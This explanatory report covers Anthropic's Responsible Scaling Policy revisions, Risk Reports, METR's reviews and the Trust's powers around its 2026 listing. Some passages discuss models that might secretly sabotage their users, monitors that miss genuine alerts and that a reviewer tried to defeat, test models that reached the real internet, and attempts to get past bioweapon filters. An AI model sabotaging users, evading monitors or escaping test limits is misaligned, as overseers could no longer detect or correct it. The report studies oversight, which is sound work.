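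The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made both risk determinations. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Neither body had to agree, and the policy set no minimum period for them to respond.

If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard, it had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete it, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to pause the training of equally capable models until its security was good enough.

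The pause rule had an exception for cases where a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The exception appeared in a footnote to the clause on amending the policy, under which the board consulted the Trust but made the decision itself.

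By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than the company wanted.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if its rivals do not. It reasoned that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the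 best models.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the rivals with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safety before it continues. It may also pause in other circumstances.

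Anthropic replaced the old thresholds and required safeguards with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

From version 2.2 to version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have kept the power to make risk determinations, and the board has kept the power to amend the policy after consulting the Trust. The table shows what changed.

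| | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.2 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When do the board and the Trust learn of a decision? | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after management approves the Risk Report | As in 3.0, with regular briefings for the Trust | As in 3.2 |
| Who else must approve? | Nobody | The board and the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |
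| What is the Trust's role in external review? | None | Anthropic consults it on the choice of reviewers | It can request a review and must approve the reviewers | As in 3.2 |
| Which employees see the fullest version? | A selected group, with minimal redactions | All staff with regular clearance, unredacted | As in 3.0 | At least 200, unredacted |

Under version 2.2, the company had to tell the trustees about a decision before acting on it, so they could object or call the directors they had elected. Under version 3.0, management does not have to tell them until after it has approved the report, and it does not have to wait for an answer.

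Two months later, version 3.2 gave the trustees more ways to check what management told them. Version 3.4 then reduced the number of employees entitled to an unredacted report. Anthropic said it was growing quickly and that some information relevant to its risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely.

### From draft to publication

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how a Risk Report should move through the company. Anthropic's specialists write the draft. For each kind of catastrophe, they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and describe any important departures from the safeguards in the company's previous report.

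Other employees then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers", while version 3.4 requires Anthropic only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic usually also asks trusted outside experts for comments.

The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do with the models. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Trust with their decisions and the internal feedback. The feedback helps trustees without a technical background see where the company's own staff disagreed with the analysis.

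Anthropic prepares a public version, from which it may remove trade secrets, private information, details that could help an attacker, and anything it cannot legally publish. Since version 3.4, it must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a reason. At least 200 employees can compare the full and public texts and complain if the public one misleads readers.

An external review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the report is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot properly judge its conclusions. Management, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive. The trustees cannot decide that a model has crossed the threshold, but without that finding they can still request a public or private review of all or part of the report.

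Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with people there. Reviewers receive an almost complete text of the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. Anthropic says it eventually wants this review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it has not yet promised this.

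Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis at release. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to send that analysis to the trustees first. They would learn about such a model mainly through their briefings, which cover training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy requires these briefings to be regular but doesn't specify how often they take place.

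### When the Trust must approve

The approval rule concerns marginal risk, which OpenAI may also take into account. A company can use marginal risk to defend a model that would be unacceptable by itself, by arguing that rivals already sell equally dangerous ones.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and relies partly on this argument, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the company's decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

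The trustees then have a veto. The policy sets them no deadline and does not let the board overrule them. Under version 2.2, the board could have lowered the required safeguards after only hearing the trustees' opinion.

But management has a lot of influence over whether the rule applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether an argument played a major role or only a supporting one. The trustees can dispute that judgment once they have the report, but by then management has made its decision. The rule also refers to approval of a Risk Report, and the policy does not explain how the rule would apply to a model released between reports.

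The rule also gives managers an incentive to rate the risk from the industry's models as low. They may need permission from two other bodies if they rate it as high, but can decide alone if they rate it as low. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has lowered a rating for this reason.

The veto is also part of a policy that can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose removing it, and the board could agree after consulting the Trust. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's board seats was vacant, so the chief executive's second vote in a tie could have carried such a change against all three directors the Trust had elected.

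### One model, two routes

A hypothetical new model can give expert help with a dangerous virus. Anthropic has trained filters to block requests for this help, but testers get past them about once in 200 attempts. The company is due to publish a Risk Report and wants to release the model at the same time.

Staff argue that the first route poses a low risk because few people would keep trying for long enough, the company would close the accounts of those who did, and anyone who succeeded would still need a laboratory. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report on 1 March. The model goes on sale on 3 March, and the trustees receive the report on 4 March.

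One trustee notices that an employee questioned the figure of one in 200 because the testers had worked for only two weeks. The trustees request an external review. Anthropic proposes a reviewer, the Trust approves, and the reviewer receives the report on 20 March. The reviewer agrees with the employee in comments that arrive on 19 April, almost seven weeks after the public began using the model.

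The trustees could have acted sooner by asking the directors to suspend sales, or by replacing directors who refused. To do either, they would have had to act on a doubt that no outsider had yet confirmed and interrupt a product that customers had already bought.

On the second route, the model and the test results are the same, but staff conclude that the risk from the industry's models is high. Two rivals already sell models with the same ability and weaker filters, and the main argument for release is that a third model with this ability would add little danger. Management still approves the report on 1 March, but it cannot proceed without the board and the Trust.

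The trustees request a review and say they will not vote until they have read it. The reviewer gets the report on 8 March and comments by 7 April. During that month, the company has to persuade the trustees, who can ask for longer tests or better filters. If the trustees refuse to approve the model, the company cannot release it, even if every director wants to sell it.

Management could then revise the report to rely on the first argument and claim that it no longer needs approval. The trustees would recognise the model and the evidence, so this would probably cause a serious dispute. But the policy names no independent person to settle it.

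### What the first outside reviewers found

Outside review of Anthropic's risk findings started before the Trust had any formal part in it. In 2025 the company wrote a trial report on sabotage, the danger that its models might secretly work against the people using them, and found the risk "very low but not negligible" (Anthropic, 2025). It showed the redacted passages to an internal team and to METR, an independent organisation, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared that October.

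METR also received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR then reviewed the section of Anthropic's first full Risk Report (February 2026) on the danger that a model could automate AI research and cause a catastrophe. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of the internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

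METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the updated review. But the reviews came out more than two months after the report, long after management had made the decisions the report described.

METR's access is the strongest evidence that these reviews are more than public relations. An outsider with only the public text could not have known what the missing passages contained or how Anthropic's own staff had criticised the draft. The reviews' weakness is their limited coverage, since a review of the section on automated research gives no assurance about the section on biological weapons, where the most serious known failure was found.

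### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The company still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, but raised its rating for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence because the models had become too capable for its best tests (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

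The report also revealed an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest announced model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a test in which models try to find the causes of problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 succeeded in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Reaching that point would also meet the first condition for a compulsory external review.

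A power over releases would not cover Model 2, which employees can use to write code and train its successors, just as it would not cover the models in OpenAI's break-in. Anthropic has started to review models before wider use inside the company, and first gave Model 2 to a limited group with better controls. This early review is much shorter than the main review that comes later. It consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved and relies largely on tests of less finished versions. Mowshowitz welcomes the step but suggests that the main review should perhaps come first, since internal use may be the greater danger.

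The trustees had not used their new power to request an external review of this report. They may have had a good reason, such as satisfactory briefings. Mowshowitz wants them to request one next time, and they have little to lose by asking, since a review would take some of Anthropic's staff time but would not delay a product. The report included a critique by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised concerns about some of the evidence. That is a useful check on the reasoning, but it can't replace an independent review because Claude is one of the models being assessed.

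Some of the evidence also takes specialist knowledge to judge. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for bad behaviour in its models' internal work, and a second set of filters to discard false alarms. These filters reduce false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases they also discarded most of the genuine ones. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records each week. A METR employee tried to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as bad as those Anthropic already knew about. A trustee told only that the monitoring found few serious problems would not know how much the system misses.

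Anthropic had also failed to notice for some time that models in its cybersecurity tests could reach the real internet. It found out only when OpenAI's break-in prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz uses this to question the claim that the company would quickly spot a dangerous model. He disagrees with several of the report's arguments and would rate the risk from misbehaving models as "medium". But he thinks well of the report overall, because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts it could have withheld.

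### The missing biological filters

Anthropic guards against biological weapons misuse with classifiers, separate AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover traffic from some of its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report.

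The failure does not mean that a contractor tried to build a weapon. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the general public, and version 2.2 allowed weaker filters for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent protection. But Anthropic had overlooked the gap for eleven months, not chosen to make an exception.

The gap still existed when Anthropic published its February Risk Report. The company has since changed that report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The board and the Trust had therefore received a finding that was too favourable, and careful reading would not have revealed the error, because management did not know about the problem either.

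Version 2.2 required management to reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, so an eleven-month gap could fall between two scheduled checks. An outside review of the reasoning might also have missed it, unless the reviewers had tested whether the filters were running on each kind of traffic. The trustees could ask for both a review of the documents and an inspection of the working systems.

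### Weaker limits and stronger scrutiny

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. An employee might have joined Anthropic, or a critic might have supported it, because it had said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. The old policy named particular dangers and what would happen if Anthropic failed to prepare for them. The new one lets Anthropic continue if it can explain why, and Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments".

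Defenders of the change can reply that the old limits were less binding than they sounded. Management decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, the board could rewrite the threshold, and Anthropic had warned in the footnote on rivals that it might lower its standards. When the company missed its three-month testing deadline in 2024, it extended the deadline. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but Anthropic addresses that law in separate documents, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy might not by itself lead to a penalty.

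Anthropic's pause rule could have restrained the company even though nobody could enforce it in court. To get around the rule, Anthropic would have had to break or rewrite it in public, when everyone could see which model it wanted to release. The prospect of that embarrassment might have made the company more cautious for a few months. By rewriting the policy before the rule stood in the way of a release, Anthropic avoided a last-minute retreat but also removed that pressure.

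Some of the Roadmap's goals are demanding. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. It compared the system with outside researchers who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in the other. It took a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished ahead of its January 2027 target, but it had set the goal and judged the result itself, and nothing in the policy would have stopped a release if it had missed the goal.

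The flexible approach also makes definitions matter more. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4, and the latest wording concerns a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. A model that made research much faster would not cross the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic says it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, which is a sensible reason. But the threshold also determines when an external review becomes compulsory, and the Trust is only consulted on changes to it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to adjust a threshold if a harmless model crosses it and to take precautions if a dangerous model technically stays below it, which would leave outsiders relying more on the company's judgment than on its rules.

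The case for version 3 is based on what the public and the trustees have learned since. The contractor gap began under the old policy, whose firm limits did not reveal it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a document that the new policy required. METR's review of the February report also let outside experts question Anthropic about passages the public could not see. Neither example proves that version 3 was the cause, since Anthropic might have found the gap anyway and METR had reviewed the company's work before the rewrite. But both suggest that detailed reports and outside readers bring out information that a pause rule does not.

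METR can publish a highly critical review of a model, but it cannot stop management from releasing the model the same day. The Trust has more power than a reviewer because it can choose directors and sometimes refuse approval, but version 3 of the policy removed its right to advance notice of ordinary decisions. Anthropic could restore that right without bringing back the pause rule. Until it does, the trustees could ask for a briefing before each important release, because the policy entitles them to regular briefings and leaves the timing open.

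## Anthropic's stock market listing and the new division of votes, 2026

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Trust kept its right to choose most of the directors. The main change was that the seven co-founders now control the general shareholder vote, however few shares they own. Employees also received a small voting role.

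The plan became public in September, when The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve special shares for the founders. Investors who bought in November knew the terms and paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's announced range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide for small investors. They paid about $81 billion in total for the 980 million shares on offer.

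### Five classes of shares

In an ordinary company, each share carries both a claim on the profits and a vote. Anthropic has largely separated the two, and in the filing it describes its structure as "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share on general matters, with 49.9% for the whole class |
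| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | The co-founders' company (a single share) | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | None | Elects and removes the Trust's directors, with no vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, Founder LLC. All seven are members at the start: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

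Their 50.1% is fixed, so if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the new owners take votes only from other Class A holders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Once all seven have done so, they will together own about 2% of the company and still have a majority of the general vote.

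Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but neither stake carries a general vote, according to the final prospectus as cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Class N shares usually become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the votes. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering.

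Several of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The rights still give suppliers a form of influence that the share classes do not limit.

### The arithmetic of three votes

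A shareholder might propose that Anthropic publish, once a year, how often the trustees objected to a Risk Report. If every Class A share voted in favour and Founder LLC voted against, the proposal would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice some shareholders never vote. If holders of only 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founders would cast about 56% of the votes. The founders could also pass their own proposals without outside support.

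A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share, which means four people while all seven remain. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, so outside shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders favour it by 60 to 40, then 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

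The same percentages apply to the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. A candidate backed by every Class A share would get 49.9% of the vote and lose to the founders' candidate. Outside investors have less say than before the listing, when holders of voting preferred stock elected one of these three directors by themselves. Yasmin Razavi held that seat. The general vote now fills all three.

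The founders and other shareholders have no vote on removing a Trust-elected director without cause. Delaware law reserves that vote to the class of shares that elected the director, and the Trust owns the only share in that class.

| Decision | Class F | All of Class A | Class T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shareholder proposal | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0 |
| Election of a director outside the Trust's seats | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0 |
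| Removal of a Trust-elected director without cause | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote the seven founders. This is true of general matters, but the founders have no vote on who fills most of the board's seats. Popular AI warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's majority of directors, as if both were shares of the same vote.

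### What the Trust's majority allows

Anthropic promises in the filing that the Trust's four directors will be a majority of the "authorized" board, meaning a majority of the seats but not necessarily of the sitting directors. One of the four seats was still empty in early October. Zinner also finds that the final prospectus requires an additional approval for one of the Trust's seats. Anyone able to withhold that approval could keep the Trust at three directors out of seven for as long as the disagreement lasted. The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive a second vote in a tie.

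Even with all four seats filled, the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or delay a model's release. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the filing that the Trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. They can advise the company and choose different directors. Their right to refuse to approve some Risk Reports is an exception in practice, but it comes from a company policy that the board can amend.

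Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic's own risk policy sets its strictest conditions for models that can automate AI research, the capability on which this plan depends. The trustees have no vote on strategy, so if they came to think the plan was reckless, they would have to find directors who shared their doubts.

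The filing also does not settle who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves most such decisions to management, but the policy has changed several times in a year, and an investor or a court would find it easier to rely on a rule in the charter.

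### The board's committees and "controlled company" status

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. The Trust elected both, so it can remove either if it thinks the committee is failing.

Anthropic's committee is part of the company board, unlike OpenAI's similarly named Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the controlling nonprofit. A board committee normally has only the powers that the full board delegates to it, and the board can take them back. The Reuters article does not describe any power for the committee to stop a model. Narasimhan and Liddell would probably need at least two more directors to vote with them to block a release that management had approved.

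Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors in charge of nominations, as a check on management. It relaxes this rule for a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, which is also meant to keep management in check, has power over its board.

Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Zinner adds that the trustees, who choose new trustees by majority vote, must notify this committee in advance. The committee has no veto, and the trustees previously had to consult the directors and the chief executive. But the advance notice will give Daniela Amodei time to argue against a person chosen to oversee her company.

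Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A trustee who keeps the other trustees' confidence could stay for decades, and nobody outside the Trust votes on renewals.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of investors could end the Trust, Fortune reported, although the founders also had a strong say. The September 2026 charter did not contain this power, so loops inferred that it came from the trust agreement.

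Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule the Trust "with the employees". If so, the arrangement has changed a great deal, because the founders would need the employees' support but not the investors'.

Other descriptions of the employees' shares are consistent with his conclusion but do not prove it. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI writes that Class E stock votes on "specified protections". The filing's cover page mentions only "certain limited matters", without naming them. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

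These descriptions could refer to different powers. An employee vote that breaks a tie between the founders and the Trust would let employees decide the dispute. If the founders only needed employees' approval to change the Trust's protections, employees could block a change but not start one. Mowshowitz's one-line conclusion also doesn't specify how many employees must agree, whether the directors or Class A holders must approve as well, or whether "overrule" means reversing one decision, rewriting the Trust's powers or abolishing it. The binding terms are in the charter and the trust agreement.

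The difference would matter if, for example, the Trust's four directors voted to delay a new model for three months so that outside experts could test it. Suppose the founders thought Anthropic would lose the market to a rival as a result. They could not vote to remove the four directors, and a shareholder resolution against the delay would not bind the board. They could try to persuade the directors or the trustees, or they could wait. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust.

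OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows how such an appeal might go. Its employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. At Anthropic, the same alliance of leaders and staff might win by voting, without anyone threatening to leave. Class E shares pay nothing, but employees of technology companies usually also own ordinary shares, so a long delay could cost them money.

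There is also a case for giving employees this role. They know the models better than investors do, and some joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. The founders would have to explain why the trustees were wrong to thousands of colleagues, some of whom would have seen the test results. A founder with a weak argument might accept the delay instead. The employees' vote would work best as a check if they could vote secretly and hear directly from the trustees.

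Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or ends up with someone else, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to Reuters, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share.

That would be weak protection, because directors have wide freedom to balance the mission against other interests, and the new owner of the share could choose who did the balancing. If the Class T share disappeared while the founders still had Class F, the general vote would presumably fill the Trust's seats as well, and the founders would then choose the entire board. They would gain more than anyone else from abolishing the Trust, which is a good reason to require another group's consent.

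### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. At least five would have to leave before that happened, so the founders could control the general vote for decades.

Their power would become more concentrated in the meantime. With seven members, four must agree on how to vote, but if only three remained and a majority of the remaining founders still decided, two would be enough. Those two would direct 50.1% of the general vote at a company worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price.

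After Class F ends, the Class A holders will have the whole general vote and can elect three directors. The Trust will keep its four seats because its share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The Trust would still act through directors, but no founders' bloc would remain to oppose it in general votes.

The board will also be split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so about a third of the directors will come up for election each year. If each group included one of the three seats outside the Trust's control, an investor would need to win elections at three annual meetings to fill all three, and the Trust's four directors would still outnumber the investor's.

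Many companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes directors quicker to respond to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Anthropic has a less common reason to want protection from a takeover, because it has long warned about powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian or malicious people.

Staggered terms could also weaken the Trust, because directors who serve them can normally be removed only for cause. If Anthropic's charter did not preserve the Trust's right to remove its directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who ignored their concerns about a model.

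### Protected from investors, but answerable to whom?

Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that owners of Class A shares would generally have no way to change the result of a shareholder vote. It also reminded them of the directors' duty to balance interests and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Investors bought the shares anyway. Large funds have fought unequal voting rights for years, but Lichtenberg notes that the companies they most want to own, usually in technology, are especially likely to have them. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those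 with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

These figures don't show that founder control makes a company more successful. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are already competing to buy the shares, so companies with founder control may have been stronger to begin with. Ritter's comparison also measures returns to shareholders, and the Trust exists for cases in which those returns conflict with other people's safety.

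Supporters of Anthropic's structure can point out that investors do not have enough votes to elect a board that promises faster releases, or to force a sale to a buyer who would abandon the safety work. Anthropic describes its co-founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have committed to giving away most of their shares. A fund manager with a quarterly target has less reason than they do to accept a delayed release.

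The objection is that the structure protects the founders' judgment along with the mission. Popular AI notes that a small group will decide questions of safety, access and acceptable use for years, and that people can't change who is in the group by buying shares or paying for a subscription. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

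The founders and the trustees can restrain each other to some extent. The Trust's directors can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even though he and his co-founders control the general vote, and the founders choose three directors who can argue with the Trust's four. But if both groups made the same mistake, such as trusting a monitoring system that missed dangerous behaviour, outsiders could not correct it by voting.

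A dissatisfied shareholder can sell, and one with at least $2 million of shares (about 24,100 at the offer price) can sue the directors over how they balance the interests. Members of the public who own no shares, for whose sake Anthropic created the Trust, have neither option.

Limiting investors' votes does not remove commercial pressure either. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026, an average of about $17 billion every 90 days. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales, and its existing models would keep earning money while it tested a new one, so it could afford to delay a single release for a few months. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it orders capacity well before it expects to use it. If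 the trustees wanted a much longer pause a few years from now, the company might already owe suppliers for computers it had planned to pay for by selling the next model.

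## What legal scholars expect of such bodies, and what older trusts and foundations show

The standard criticism of bodies like Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation is that they will give way once enough money is at stake. Some scholars worry instead that people who answer to nobody will use their powers recklessly. Neither body is old enough to show whether either worry is justified, but other companies have had similar arrangements for longer. Danish foundations have controlled large businesses for more than a century, a charitable trust controls the American chocolate maker Hershey, and since 2020 an outside board has reviewed Meta's decisions about what people may post.

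### The case for people without a stake

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) model how a financial stake affects decisions about harm. They imagine a company that can earn $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Polluting is worse for society because it yields a net gain of only $90. A shareholder who gives harm to others a weight of λ, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it in full, compares $100 with $150 − $60λ. The shareholder prefers not to pollute only if λ is greater than 5/6, so someone who counts strangers' losses at 80% of their own would still vote to pollute.

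Trustees who own no shares give up nothing by refusing the extra $50, which is the basic argument for letting them choose directors. But the model assumes that people feel responsible for harm in proportion to the shares they own, so taken literally, it gives a trustee with no shares no reason to prefer either choice. Their motive for preventing the harm has to come from their convictions, their reputations or their sense of what the job requires.

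A company can also gain from a promise it cannot break. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, give the example of employees, who are more loyal if they trust the company not to dismiss them whenever that would raise profits. An owner with no personal profit motive makes such a promise easier to believe. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, similarly describes Anthropic as selling trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drug companies, which makes its restraint part of the product.

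This protects the public only where customers share the public's interests. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon.

Investors may also dislike a promise that is too firm. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons for other companies from OpenAI's crisis. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, one lesson is that a company with a watertight commitment to put safety before profit would raise less capital than a rival that left the matter vague. In Anthropic's November share sale, investors paid more than the announced range. That looks like a counterexample, but it fits Tallarita's argument equally well if they bought because they did not expect the Trust to cost them much.

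### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure pushes companies to abandon their social commitments. In their model, hostile takeovers cause it. Suppose a clean company is worth $100, and a bidder who wants to pollute offers $120, adding that anyone who refuses will have to sell later at $110. A shareholder with a tiny holding cannot affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, selling early brings $120 instead of $110. If it fails, the seller still gets $120 and can buy back at $100. Everyone therefore sells, including people who would have voted against polluting, and the bidder makes at least $30.

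By 2017 the two economists thought this danger had receded in the United States, because takeover defences usually force a bidder to win a vote first. They expected some drift to continue because many directors wrongly believed that the law required them to maximise the share price. Both causes are weak at Anthropic, because no hostile bidder can outvote the founders and the Trust, and the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance interests. Under the original theory, the company should therefore be nearly immune to drift.

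*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, traces the pressure to employees and suppliers instead. AI developers pay scarce engineers, and sometimes suppliers of computing power, partly in shares. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder and also provide something the developer can't easily replace. Salaried employees usually prefer a stable employer, but employees with shares may prefer a gamble, since success could make them rich and another laboratory would hire them after a failure. When OpenAI's staff sold shares in February 2024, the sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. As for suppliers, Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

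Tallarita also argues that Microsoft's job offer during the crisis would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, and that any company with strict rules is exposed to the same tactic as long as its staff can take their knowledge elsewhere.

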